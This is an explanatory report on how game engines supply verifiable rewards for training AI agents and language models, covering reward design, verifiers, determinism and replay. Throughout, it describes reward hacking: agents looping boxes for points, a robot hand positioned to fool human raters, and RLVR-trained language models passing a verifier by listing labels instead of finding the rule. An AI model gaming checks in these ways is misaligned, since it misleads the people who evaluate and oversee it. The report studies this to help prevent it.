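# Game engines as a source of verifiable reward, and how agents exploit them

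## Rewards, verifiers and the intended task

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number that scores the result, and changes so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Games suit this training because their software already keeps score and detects wins, so a computer can score millions of attempts without a human judge. But the scoring code checks only the conditions somebody wrote into it, and learning programs often find ways to meet those conditions without doing what the designers wanted. Researchers call this reward hacking.

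Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, is simple enough to serve as a complete example. The player walks on a grid of floor and walls and has to push every box onto a marked target square. A push works only if the square on the far side of the box is free, and the player cannot pull boxes. A box in a corner is therefore stuck there, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable.

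### States, actions and rewards

The learning program is the agent, and everything it interacts with is the environment. At each step the agent observes a state (in Sokoban, the positions of the player, boxes, walls and targets) and picks an action (up, down, left or right). The environment then returns a new state and a reward, which is a single number. An episode is one attempt at a level, from the starting layout until the player solves it or runs out of moves. A trajectory is the full record of states, actions and rewards in an episode. The agent's policy is its rule for acting, which assigns a probability to each possible action given the state.

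Training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which adds up the rewards still to come and counts later ones for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k R_{t+k+1}$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and the discount rate $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. Rewards after the end of an episode count as zero. The discount rate can determine whether an agent pursues a delayed reward. Suppose solving a level takes fifty moves and earns 10 points. At the first move, those points are worth about 6.1 with $\gamma = 0.99$ but only about 0.06 with $\gamma = 0.9$, which gives the agent almost no reason to pursue them.

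The rules of Sokoban don't specify reward values, so researchers have to choose them, and their choices have differed. *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) used levels with four boxes and rewarded progress toward the solution as well as the solution itself. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) kept that scheme but cut the penalty for each move to a tenth. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used small levels with a single box and rewarded only a solved puzzle.

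| Reward scheme | Each move | Box onto target | Box off target | Level solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Imagination-Augmented Agents for Deep Reinforcement Learning* | −0.1 | +1 | −1 | +10 |
| *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* | −0.01 | +1 | −1 | +10 |
| *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |

The rewards for single boxes are shaping rewards, extra rewards for progress towards a goal that the agent would otherwise reach too rarely to learn from. They were nearly necessary in the 2017 work because random moves almost never solve a four-box level.

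The designers penalized pushing a box off its target to block an exploit they had foreseen. Without the penalty, an agent could repeatedly push a box off its target, walk round it and push it back on, collecting a point each time. On open floor each lap takes six moves, so under the 2017 reward values it would earn 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 points. Those levels stopped after 120 moves, and the best agents needed about 50 to finish one. Ignoring discounting, solving the level directly in 50 moves earns 4 + 10 − 5 = 9 points. An agent that spent 66 moves on eleven laps before solving it would earn 13.4. With the penalty, each lap loses 0.6 points, so the agent gains nothing by repeating it.

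A game engine and a wrapper together produce the reward. This report uses "game engine" broadly, to mean any software that holds a game's state and applies rules or physics to each action. This includes rule programs for board games, emulators of old consoles, gridworlds like Sokoban, physics simulators, and the commercial and open-source engines on which studios build games, such as Unity, Unreal and Godot. The wrapper is the code around the engine that passes observations and actions back and forth and computes the reward. In Sokoban, the engine determines where the boxes are after a push, while the wrapper sets the reward for solving a level at 10 points.

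### Verifiers

The all-or-nothing scheme in the last row of the table is an example of a verifier. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Game Development as a Verifiable Trajectory Data Engine*, define a verifier as an automatic function

$$V: \mathcal{X} \times \mathcal{Y} \to \mathcal{R}$$

that takes a task $x$ and a candidate output $y$ and returns a reward $r = V(x, y)$ by an explicit criterion. For Sokoban, $x$ is a starting layout and $y$ is a list of moves. The engine plays the moves from that layout, and $V(x, y)$ is 1 if every target then holds a box and 0 if not.

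Zhou and colleagues count a task as automatically verifiable when running the verifier takes much less work than producing the output. Sokoban easily meets this standard. In the 2017 experiments, a standard search method that looks ahead by simulating moves needed about 25,000 simulated steps per level to solve 87% of levels. Checking a finished solution takes one step per move, or around fifty steps.

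Verifiers became central to training language models because the older sources of reward were expensive and unreliable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model trains on the reward model's scores. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) for a simpler method, which keeps the training objective but replaces the reward model with a function that gives a fixed reward for a verifiably correct answer and zero otherwise. As the survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) points out, this removes the subjectivity of human preferences and the cost of collecting them. *Tulu 3* applied the method to mathematics and to instructions where a program can check compliance. Games are also suitable, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide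 to Agentic AI* (2026) lists their win-or-loss outcomes among the verifiable domains, alongside unit tests for code and proof checking for logic.

People and learned judges can also be fooled. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 first-hand accounts of surprising behaviour by learning systems, retells the case of a simulated robot hand that human raters were training to grasp objects. The raters saw the scene from a single camera, and the agent learned to place the hand between the camera and the object so that it seemed to be holding the object. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) notes that learned judges have blind spots too, and that during RLHF a model can drift towards outputs that score well but read as nonsense.

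Explicit rules seemed to solve the problem of reward hacking. The Chinese company DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) said that rule-based checking resists manipulation or exploitation. A month later, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explained that the company had not used neural reward models in its reasoning training because it had seen that they were vulnerable to reward hacking at scale. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) went further, arguing that verifiable rewards effectively eliminate the risk because no model can trick a compiler or a proof checker.

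That last claim conflates passing a check with doing the intended task. A model cannot persuade a compiler to accept a program that does not compile, but a program that compiles may still not be the one somebody wanted. The same survey acknowledges that models will produce solutions that pass verification and fail to generalize. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) documents this in a task where models had to work out a general rule from labelled examples, such as "trains carrying red cars go east". Models trained with RLVR, including GPT-5 and Olmo3, tended to skip the rule and list each train's label. The list passed because the verifier tested only whether an answer gave the right labels for the examples. GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Ministral, which had no such training, did not take the shortcut. The models that did take it had not tricked the verifier in the survey's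 sense, since it ran exactly as programmed but included no test for the rule.

A similar problem can arise in Sokoban. If the designers want an agent that can plan but train it repeatedly on the same hundred levels, it can earn full reward by memorizing a list of moves for each level, because the verifier doesn't test for planning. The 2017 designers addressed this outside the reward by generating a new level for every episode. Of 40 million levels, fewer than 0.7% were repeats.

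### A condition met and a task done

The intended task is what the designers want the agent to do, whether or not the reward captures it. An engine can verify that a condition in its code was met, but not that the condition expresses what the designers wanted, because the engine holds only the game's state and not the designers' intentions. Zhou and colleagues make the same distinction for software that builds game scenes. They say an engine can report that two objects intersect, that a script fails or that a test character reached the exit, but not whether a cutscene has the right mood.

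A reward can fail to capture the intended task even when the task involves nothing as hard to define as mood. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) describes a Sokoban-style level in which the agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square and loses 1 point per step. A box blocks the way. The shorter route pushes the box down, where the agent can never retrieve it, while a longer route pushes it to the right, where it remains movable. The designers want the agent to take the longer route, just as one would want a robot to cross a room without breaking a vase, but the reward contains no term for the box.

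To measure what the reward omits, Leike and colleagues gave the level a second function that the agent never sees. It equals the reward minus 5 points if the box ends up against a continuous wall, or minus 10 if it ends up in a corner. The two functions are examples of an observed reward, which the agent trains on or receives as it plays, and a hidden score, which separately measures the intended task. Suppose the careful route takes two extra steps and the short one leaves the box in a corner. The short route then earns 2 points more in observed reward but 8 points less in hidden score. An agent that gets better at earning the observed reward will settle on the short route, because that reward is the only standard it has.

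Çağatan and Zhao gave a text version of this level to four language models without any further training. GPT-5-mini averaged 41.18 points of observed reward, out of a possible 45 or so, and 34.78 on the hidden score. If the penalties are those of the original level, an episode can lose at most 10 points, so the average gap of 6.4 points means that the box got stuck in at least 64% of episodes. For the other three models, the same calculation gives minimums between 83% and 95%.

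The test is arguably unfair, because the prompt described the grid and the available actions but not the goal or the reward, so no model could have learned from it that the box mattered. Çağatan and Zhao do not treat this level as a strong case of reward hacking, since the best models came near the maximum on both measures. Leike and colleagues had already granted that scoring an agent on a function it cannot observe may look unfair, but answered that designers of real systems will leave things out too. This unfairness is a reason not to blame the agent, but the hidden score can still show what the reward left out.

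*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) proves that careful monitoring of training cannot, in general, replace a hidden score. The paper defines $R(x, y)$ as the verifier's reward and $c(x, y)$ as a function that is 1 when an output is truly correct and 0 when it is not. An accepted error is an output with $R = 1$ and $c = 0$. If two worlds have the same verifier but only one has accepted errors, training still runs identically in both, because it uses $R$ and never $c$. It therefore produces the same logs, including every gradient. A monitor that reads only those logs must raise the alarm equally often in both worlds, however much is logged.

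The theorem applies only to records that contain no information about correctness beyond the verifier's own output. A person who watches a few replays and sees boxes jammed into corners adds the missing information, because they know what the level was for. Some outside knowledge of this kind is necessary, whether it comes through replays, audits or a hidden score.

### Reward hacking

A proxy reward is a reward that stands in for the intended task but can diverge from it. Reward hacking, or specification gaming, means earning high reward in a way that fails the intended task, and an exploit is a particular behaviour that does so. Surprising behaviour is not an exploit if it serves the intended task. When the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37 against Lee Sedol in 2016, experts at first suspected a mistake, but the move helped to win the game, which was what the designers wanted. Reward hacking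 also does not imply an intention to cheat, since the agent may have no information about the intended task.

Proxies tend to fail when they are optimized, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. Dharna and colleagues give its common form: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." In the Sokoban scheme without the penalty for pushing boxes off targets, the number of times a box lands on a target is a decent measure of how well people are doing when they play normally. Once an agent is rewarded for that number, it stops being a reliable measure, because training searches for whatever raises it, including pushing a box on and off a target repeatedly, which a sensible player wouldn't do.

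Dharna and colleagues sort reward hacking into two overlapping kinds, according to where the fault lies. In the first, the agent follows the rules of the game and the scoring, but the scoring favours something other than the goal, as in the box loop. In the second, the reward is reasonable but the environment lets the agent bypass the task. For example, a bug in a Sokoban program might let the player push a box through a wall. "All boxes on targets" is still a good condition, but the agent can meet it without solving the puzzle. Designers usually address the first kind by changing the reward, and the second by fixing the bug or enforcing a rule they had taken for granted.

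The boundary between a faulty reward and a faulty environment is blurred because the two together define the task. In Leike and colleagues' level, a designer could remove the fault by adding a penalty for stuck boxes, which changes the reward, or by redrawing the walls so that no route traps the box, which changes the environment. In the racing game CoastRunners, an agent circled a lagoon hitting targets instead of finishing the course. Dharna and colleagues similarly argue that the same scoring rule would probably have done no harm if the targets had been elsewhere.

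## How a game engine computes a reward, and what determinism adds

Several steps of ordinary code run between an agent's move and its reward, and each can fail differently. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which a wrapper handles every action first, so the agent never interacts with the game directly.

### From an action to a reward

An agent built only for Sokoban picks one of four numbered actions, but a language model writes text, and the wrapper has to find a move in it. *VisGym* (2026), a collection of environments for models that handle both images and text, gives the procedure in a few lines of code. The wrapper first parses the model's text into the name of an action and its details. If that fails, the step ends and the model receives the message "invalid format". If the action parses but isn't one of the permitted ones, the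 model receives "invalid action". Only an action that passes both checks reaches the game and changes its state. If the action ends the episode, the wrapper computes a reward from the final state. On every other step the reward is zero.

A capable player can score poorly when the parser can't read its answers. *ChessArena* (2025), a chess competition for language models, counted unreadable answers separately from illegal moves. OpenAI's o3, playing without a list of legal moves, gave unreadable answers 51.1% of the time and illegal moves only 1.6% of the time. Of its legal moves, 78.6% counted as top moves, compared with 87.5% for the dedicated chess program Maia-1100. Judged only by its overall rate of legal moves, 47.3%, o3 would have seemed to barely know the rules.

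Wrappers also differ in how they handle invalid output, which can lose the game under one wrapper and only waste an action under another. *Game Arena* (2026) accepts small errors in chess notation, such as a missing check sign, but after an invalid move it tells the model only that the move was invalid. The model gets three retries and loses the game on the fourth failure. *LLM CHESS* (2025) gives more feedback. Its wrapper returns the list of available commands after an unreadable answer, and the move and the position after an illegal move. *AtariBench* (2026), where models play old console games, replaces invalid output with a "no-op", an action that does nothing, and continues the game.

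Inaction can also be harmful. In the Atari game Breakout, a player who loses the ball has to press start to serve the next one, so a model that fails to work this out from the screen can stall the game indefinitely. Partly for this reason, *AtariBench* added short text messages about such events.

In training, designers often penalize invalid output. *Reinforced Language Models for Sequential Decision Making* (2025) starts from the game's own reward and subtracts 0.5 for each invalid action. It also subtracts 0.5 for each missing or misplaced tag, 0.5 for any text after the final tag, and up to 0.5 for length. *MAGE* (2026) gives 10 points for a win, −10 for a loss and 0 for an episode with no clear result. It adds a penalty of 0.5 for invalid actions and a length penalty that starts at half the maximum length and rises linearly to 1. These penalties are small next to the reward for a win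 and probably do little harm. The zero for an unfinished game looks riskier, because an agent about to lose could score 10 points more by prolonging the game until it ended without a result, if the rules allowed that.

Once an action passes the checks, a turn-based engine applies it and finishes updating the game before the wrapper reads the result. Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020) kept this arrangement in *The NetHack Learning Environment*, which adapts the dungeon game NetHack for training. They left the rules alone and changed the source code only to control the random numbers and expose the game's internal state. Real-time engines, by contrast, run physics and display on separate cycles. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021) note in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* that the displayed state can lag behind the commands on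 an overloaded machine. A wrapper that computes its reward from the display could then score an out-of-date state. A faulty detector at this stage can also reward events that never happened.

Researchers may change a correctly read reward before it reaches the agent. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) surveyed how researchers trained agents on games for the Atari 2600 console, whose point values can differ greatly from game to game. Some researchers divided every reward by the first non-zero reward the agent earned. Deep Q-Networks (DQN), the first algorithm to reach human level on a large share of these games, kept only the sign, so every gain counted as 1 and every loss as −1. This made it easier to use the same training settings for every game, but it also changed the task, because two 10-point targets became worth more than one 1,000-point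 target.

The survey also found that researchers disagreed about when to end a training episode. Some ended it whenever the agent lost a life, hoping to teach it to avoid dying, while others waited for the end of the game. Machado and colleagues recommended waiting, because the lost-life signal is specific to certain games and there was evidence that using it could make agents worse.

### Outcome, score and shaping

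The final outcome of a game is the reward that follows the intended task most closely. The rules of Go and chess define winning, so a reward of 1 for a win is very nearly what the designers want, but a model can win for the wrong reason. *ChessArena* tested a small model, Qwen3-8B-Chess, with and without a list of legal moves. It won seven games in each condition. With the list, it won all seven by checkmate, but without the list, it won all seven because the opponent forfeited. A reward for winning would have scored both sets of wins the same.

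The drawback of outcome rewards is that they arrive only once per game. After a forty-move game, the agent can't tell from a single number which moves led to it, so it has to play many games to distinguish good moves from bad.

In-game score arrives much more often, sometimes every few seconds, and the game already computes it. But the game's designers meant the score to guide and reward human players, who can usually tell that the points are secondary. Machado and colleagues warn that in some games an agent can maximize its score by repeatedly collecting small rewards and ignoring what a person would consider the main goal.

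Designers can make shaping rewards as frequent as they like, but how closely those rewards track the task depends on how well the designers guessed what progress looks like. Sokoban's point for each box on a target was a reasonable guess, but it still needed a penalty to stop agents from pushing a box on and off a target to collect the point repeatedly. Dharna and colleagues observe that such rewards replace the true objective with a proxy.

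NetHack shows why designers accept that risk. The player wins, or "ascends", by descending through more than 50 randomly generated levels, retrieving an amulet, climbing back out and offering it to a god. Death is permanent. According to Küttler and colleagues, successful games by experts usually last tens of thousands of turns, while an average successful game can easily last hundreds of thousands.

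A program can easily detect an ascension, but an untrained agent never produces one. If a million attempts all end in death with a reward of zero, training has no attempt better than the others to reinforce. Dharna and colleagues explain that this is why researchers commonly train NetHack agents on score instead.

In the score task that Küttler and colleagues provide, the reward at each step is the change in the game's score $S$:

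$$R_{t+1} = S_{t+1} - S_t$$

The undiscounted sum of these rewards over an episode of $n$ steps is $S_n - S_0$, because the intermediate scores cancel. The agent therefore receives its final score gradually, with each part coming close to the action that earned it. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026), which trains language agents on NetHack, still uses this reward. The original suite also includes smaller tasks, such as finding a staircase, eating, collecting gold and locating a character called the Oracle.

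Score is a mediocre guide to winning. It rises with depth, kills, gold and knowledge of magic items, and Küttler and colleagues call it a sensible proxy for incremental progress. But they doubted that maximizing it would be enough to solve the game, and expert players can win with a low score. On one public server, winning scores ranged from the low hundreds of thousands to tens of millions. Agents trained on score have sometimes stayed on the early levels killing monsters. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* therefore reports a second measure, from the BALROG benchmark, which converts the dungeon level and experience level an agent reached into the probability that a human player who got that far would win. The starting levels count as 0% and ascension as 100%. This probability works as a hidden score because the agent trains only on points.

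Whether an outcome is too rare to learn from depends on the agent. In 2020, Küttler and colleagues believed that machine learning would not solve NetHack in the foreseeable future. They defined solving it as ten ascensions (wins) in a row, with random characters and unseen dungeons. *An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ascended on September 21, 2026, on its third attempt and after 37,140 turns. As far as Kenny could determine, this was the first recorded win by a language-model agent.

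Three games are too few to estimate how often Astra would win. In *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026) describe the wins by AI agents and hand-written bots as narrow and reliant on lucky dungeons and easier characters. However, they work for Antithesis, a software-testing company promoting its own way of beating the game. Still, if a model won even one game in fifty, training that rewards only the outcome would have wins to reinforce.

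Discounting could still shrink that reward to almost nothing. If each turn counts as one step, a win worth 1 point at the end of Astra's game is worth about 0.02 at the first move with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9999$, and less than $10^{-16}$ with $\gamma = 0.999$. Training on the outcome of a game this long requires a discount factor very close to 1, or no discounting.

### Determinism and replay

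An engine is deterministic if the same starting state, seed and actions always give the same result. The seed belongs in the definition because most randomness in games is really arithmetic. A pseudo-random number generator turns one starting number, the seed, into a long sequence that looks random but repeats exactly whenever the seed is the same. In a deterministic engine, the trajectory $\tau$ is a function of the starting state $s_0$, the seed $z$ and the list of actions:

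$$\tau = F(s_0, z, a_0, a_1, \dots, a_{n-1})$$

Determinism makes a claimed success easy to check. A researcher who claims that an agent solved a level can publish the engine's version, the starting state, the seed and the actions. Anyone else can then replay the run and see whether it solves the level.

Replay's second use, which matters more for reward hacking, is computing new hidden scores after training. Researchers who think of a better score can run the stored actions again and compute it without any more training. For example, if they start to worry about boxes in corners a month later, they can go back and count them. Replay also helps with debugging. The test characters that Zhou and colleagues describe run with a specified seed, so if one gets stuck, a developer can reproduce the failure and find the cause.

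But replay also reproduces bugs, so a player who walked through a wall in the original run will walk through it in every replay.

### What breaks determinism

Gridworlds and board games are fairly easy to make deterministic because their states consist of whole numbers and nothing happens between moves. Engines built for real-time play are harder to make deterministic. Their developers prioritize smooth performance. Chance and colleagues point out that players don't need the same actions to produce the same outcome and may even enjoy some variation. But people who test self-driving cars in these engines need determinism, because a test that fails only sometimes is hard to debug.

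One cause of variation is the length of the time step. A physics engine advances the world in small steps, and many games set each step to the time the previous frame took to draw. A busy machine draws frames more slowly, so the engine takes longer steps and computes different motion. For example, an object might fall from rest for one second, with gravity rounded to 10 metres per second squared. If a crude engine moves the object at its current speed and then updates the speed, the object falls 4.75 metres with twenty steps and 4.5 metres with ten. A fixed time step removes this source of variation.

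Parallel work is another cause of non-determinism. Engines divide their calculations among threads, which are sequences of instructions that run side by side, and the operating system may schedule them in a different order on each run. This can change the arithmetic, because computers round decimal numbers and the rounding depends on the order of addition. In standard double precision, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Chance and colleagues argue that rounding itself does not cause non-determinism, though people often blame it, since the same program on the same hardware makes the same rounding errors every time if it works in the same order. Non-determinism arises when threads, a graphics processor or a different compiler setting change that order.

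Pathfinding can also break determinism. Game characters commonly find routes with a search algorithm called A*, which sometimes must choose between equally promising ones. If it breaks ties at random, or by some detail of the computer's memory that changes between runs, a character may take a different path.

Chance and colleagues tested how close CARLA, an open-source driving simulator built on Unreal Engine, comes to being deterministic. They fixed the physics step at 0.05 seconds and sent cars and pedestrians along hard-coded routes at a T-junction. They repeated each of six scenarios a thousand times, some with unrelated work loading the machine's processors to as much as 95%. In a deterministic engine, each car would be in the same place at the same moment of every run. The researchers reported the largest standard deviation in any actor's position at any moment, having set a tolerance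 of 1 cm in advance.

| Scenario | Largest deviation, all data | Largest deviation before any collision, load up to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars, collision | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, one car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | effectively zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | effectively zero | effectively zero |

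Collisions involving cars caused the most variation between runs. In the scenario where a car hit a pedestrian, the position of a second, uninvolved car also began to vary about five seconds later. In an earlier study by the same team, Unreal's settings for more deterministic behaviour made no significant difference. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the variation under heavy load but did not remove it.

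The failures can also be rare. In initial tests, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly and three were off by about 10 cm or more. At that rate, a hundred runs would have had a 74% chance of showing nothing wrong. Chance and colleagues reported the worst case because an average would have hidden the three bad runs. Their figures come from one computer and a now outdated version of Unreal, and they warn that other systems may behave differently. Anyone who relies on replay in a physics engine would have to measure how closely runs agree on their own system.

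Even small deviations can change a reward, because verifiers tend to have sharp thresholds. If a wrapper rewards a car for stopping within 50 cm of a line, a car that stopped 45 cm away in training may stop 55 cm away in the replay and fail the check, although nobody cheated. Designers can reduce the problem by fixing time steps and seeds, running the engine on a lightly loaded machine, and ending episodes at the first collision. They can also state a tolerance and withhold the reward from results too close to the threshold to reproduce reliably.

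### Memorized action sequences

Determinism helps the agent as well as the person checking it. If a game always starts in the same state and responds to the same actions in the same way, an agent can find one good sequence of actions and repeat it without looking at the screen. Researchers call this an open-loop policy, as opposed to a closed-loop policy, which chooses each action based on what has just happened.

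The Atari 2600 had no source of randomness, and the original Arcade Learning Environment, the standard software for training agents on its games, was fully deterministic. To show what determinism allows, Machado and colleagues tested an algorithm called the Brute. It keeps a tree of every history of actions and observations it has tried, follows the best one found so far, and occasionally tries a random action to look for a better one. Because the same actions always produce the same result, one try establishes exactly what a sequence scores. In an earlier evaluation, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

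The remedy they proposed was "sticky actions". At every time step, with probability $\varsigma$, the environment ignores the agent's new action $a$ and repeats the action it executed last:

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

They set $\varsigma$ to 0.25. An agent that watches the screen loses little performance, since a new action takes effect on average only a third of a time step late and the agent can respond to what happened. A memorized sequence usually fails, because each switch to a different action happens on schedule with probability 0.75. A sequence with only twenty switches runs exactly as planned about 0.3% of the time.

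Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with DQN and with Sarsa(λ), an older learning method that they ran on hand-designed features of the screen. The table gives average scores without and with sticky actions.

| Game | Brute | Sarsa(λ) | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 → 308 | 4,173 → 3,411 | 3,501 → 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 → 428 | 2,098 → 1,851 | 4,687 → 4,552 |
| Freeway | 1.1 → 0.0 | 32.1 → 31.8 | 32.2 → 31.6 |
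| Seaquest | 621 → 81 | 1,340 → 1,204 | 1,397 → 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 → 148 | 723 → 583 | 673 → 687 |

Without sticky actions, the Brute, which memorizes action sequences, led in Asterix and Space Invaders, with about twice DQN's score in each. With sticky actions, it came last in all five games and lost 96% of its score in Asterix, while DQN, which reacts to the game, hardly changed. The paper concludes that only the Brute suffered substantially, but this slightly understates the effect on Sarsa(λ), which lost nearly a fifth of its score in two games.

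Other researchers had randomized the start of each episode, either with a random number of no-ops or by starting from a random point in a human player's game. Machado and colleagues found that methods like the Brute still did well because everything after the start remained deterministic. Replacing some actions with random ones disrupts memorized sequences but can also ruin good play. In Q*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid, one random action can send the character over the edge. With sticky actions, an agent near the edge can switch to a no-op early and will probably be safe.

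A real-time engine with unpredictable delays would also defeat memorization, but nobody could reproduce the results. Sticky actions are reproducible because their randomness comes from a seeded generator. A researcher who records the seed can replay the episode exactly, while the agent cannot predict which actions will stick.

### Fresh seeds

Sticky actions became part of the Arcade Learning Environment. Many newer environments vary the game itself. Küttler and colleagues changed NetHack's seed after every training episode, giving the agent a new dungeon each time, and asked researchers to report results on unseen seeds. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* likewise generates each episode from a fresh seed, so the agent is very unlikely to meet the same level twice. Changing the seed also rules out methods such as Go-Explore, which had produced the best results on the Atari game Montezuma's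 Revenge by memorizing action sequences that led back to places it had visited.

Fresh seeds protect a game only while the agent can neither predict the random numbers nor replay the same seed until something works. According to Ryan and colleagues, a NetHack bot called SWAGGINZZZ predicted the game's random numbers in 2019 and manipulated them to win at record speed, and developers quickly patched the game. During testing, the rules of Küttler and colleagues forbid an agent from manipulating the random number generator or reloading a saved game after a bad result. They do not forbid either during training.

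Even NetHack becomes tractable with repeated attempts at the same seed. Ryan and colleagues run it on a deterministic hypervisor, software that makes an entire virtual computer repeat itself exactly, and search for a sequence of actions that wins. They report finding one within five minutes on nearly 80% of seeds, with a median time of under two minutes for successful searches. Anyone with the same set-up can verify a win by replaying the sequence, but the sequence is of no use in a dungeon generated from another seed.

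## Training language models on rewards from games

Researchers who train language models on Sokoban or tic-tac-toe usually want to improve the models' general reasoning, and seldom care much how well they play. The game's reward is then a proxy for general reasoning, and tests unrelated to games serve as the hidden score.

Games are attractive because good training problems are scarce. *SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) points out that training on mathematics and code depends on people to select problems and supply answers. *GRL* (2025), a Google blog post by a team at UC San Diego, adds that those tasks are often narrow and short, while games require planning over many steps. A game engine can produce new problems with almost no effort, and the code that runs the game can also check the answers.

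Designers can also set a game's difficulty, which matters because of how the training works. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same task and reinforces those that score above the group's average. In its simplest form, attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ attempts has the advantage

$$A_i = r_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} r_j$$

where $r_i$ is its reward. If three of twelve attempts earn 1 point and the others earn 0, each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure −0.25. (Standard GRPO also divides by the group's standard deviation.) If all twelve succeed or all twelve fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. The useful tasks are therefore those the model solves some of the time. Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Play to Generalize*, used a similar method to train a model on the arcade game Snake,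 where a longer snake leaves fewer safe moves. Limiting the snakes to five squares raised the model's average on outside benchmarks from 60.6% to 62.3%.

### Questions generated from game code

*Game-RL* (Tong, Tang and colleagues, 2026) turns games into questions about screenshots and trains models on those questions instead of having them play. This format suits vision-language models, which take both images and text. The procedure has three steps, which the paper illustrates with Sokoban.

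1. A language model writes the game. For Sokoban, a one-line prompt is enough. The code includes a function that carries out a move and handles walls and boxes.
2. The researchers, helped by a language model, write question templates. One template asks where the player will end up after a given list of moves, and has blanks for the moves, the options and a worked answer.
3. A second program, the "data engine", fills in the blanks. It creates a random level, picks random moves, runs them through the game's own move function and records each position. A player at (2, 3) who tries to go left, up, down and down ends at (2, 2), because something blocks the last move.

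These answers are only as reliable as the game code, so the researchers ran each game and data engine by hand and sent any errors back to the language model. The worked answers were repetitive, so they also had a model paraphrase them and filtered out bad results.

The resulting dataset, GameQA, has 30 games, 158 tasks and about 140,000 questions. Most questions are multiple choice, typically with seven or eight options, and the rest need a short answer such as a number. The training questions come from 20 of the games, and the other ten are used only for testing.

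Tong and colleagues trained three models with GRPO on 5,000 questions, sampling twelve attempts at each. A correct final answer earned 1 point and anything else earned 0. A second language model, rather than code alone, judged whether each answer matched the reference, because a model might write the same answer as "(2, 3)" or "x=2, y=3". People reviewed 300 of these judgments and found no mistakes, which is good evidence that errors were rare, though the error rate could still have been up to about 1%.

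The researchers then tested the models on seven public benchmarks. Three cover mathematics with diagrams (MathVista, MathVerse and MathVision), two cover college-level subjects (MMMU and MMMU-Pro), one covers charts (CharXiv) and one covers general image understanding (MMBench). The table gives percentage scores before and after training.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL2.5-8B | InternVL3-8B |
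|---|---|---|---|
| MathVista | 66.62 → 68.48 | 57.43 → 62.38 | 68.72 → 73.24 |
| MathVerse | 45.10 → 48.60 | 35.85 → 38.72 | 49.76 → 51.40 |
| MathVision | 30.17 → 32.48 | 28.62 → 31.87 | 35.24 → 38.05 |
| MMMU | 49.78 → 51.96 | 47.92 → 48.91 | 56.85 → 57.82 |
| MMMU-Pro | 36.32 → 39.99 | 37.20 → 39.08 | 43.59 → 45.10 |
| CharXiv | 37.92 → 42.08 | 31.68 → 35.66 | 38.92 → 40.75 |
| MMBench | 84.05 → 85.00 | 81.90 → 82.18 | 85.98 → 86.36 |
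| Average | 50.00 → 52.65 | 45.80 → 48.40 | 54.15 → 56.05 |

All 21 scores rose slightly. The much larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B averages 60.95%, so training on games closed about a quarter of the gap between the small Qwen model and the large one.

Tong and colleagues also compared GameQA with three sets of mathematical problems, using the same model and method. Training on 5,000 game questions raised the average by 2.37 points, while 8,000 mathematical problems raised it by 1.59, 1.92 or 2.87 points, depending on the set. This is impressive for data that contains no mathematical problems. But the model's MMBench score fell by half a point in this comparison, so the smallest gains in the table may be noise. An earlier version of the paper, Tong, Tang and colleagues (2025), *Game-RL*, also included a fourth model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B, which the final version leaves out. That model gained only 1.04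 points on average and got slightly worse at MathVision.

### Rewards from whole episodes

In the system Google describes, the model plays the game and has to deal with the consequences of its own moves, unlike a model that answers GameQA questions. It might play for up to five turns, for example. At each turn it receives the current state, reasons in text and outputs a series of actions. The game returns a new state and a reward based on wins, score and a penalty for steps. A training algorithm called PPO, which estimates the expected return with a second network, is then used to identify which outputs did better than that estimate.

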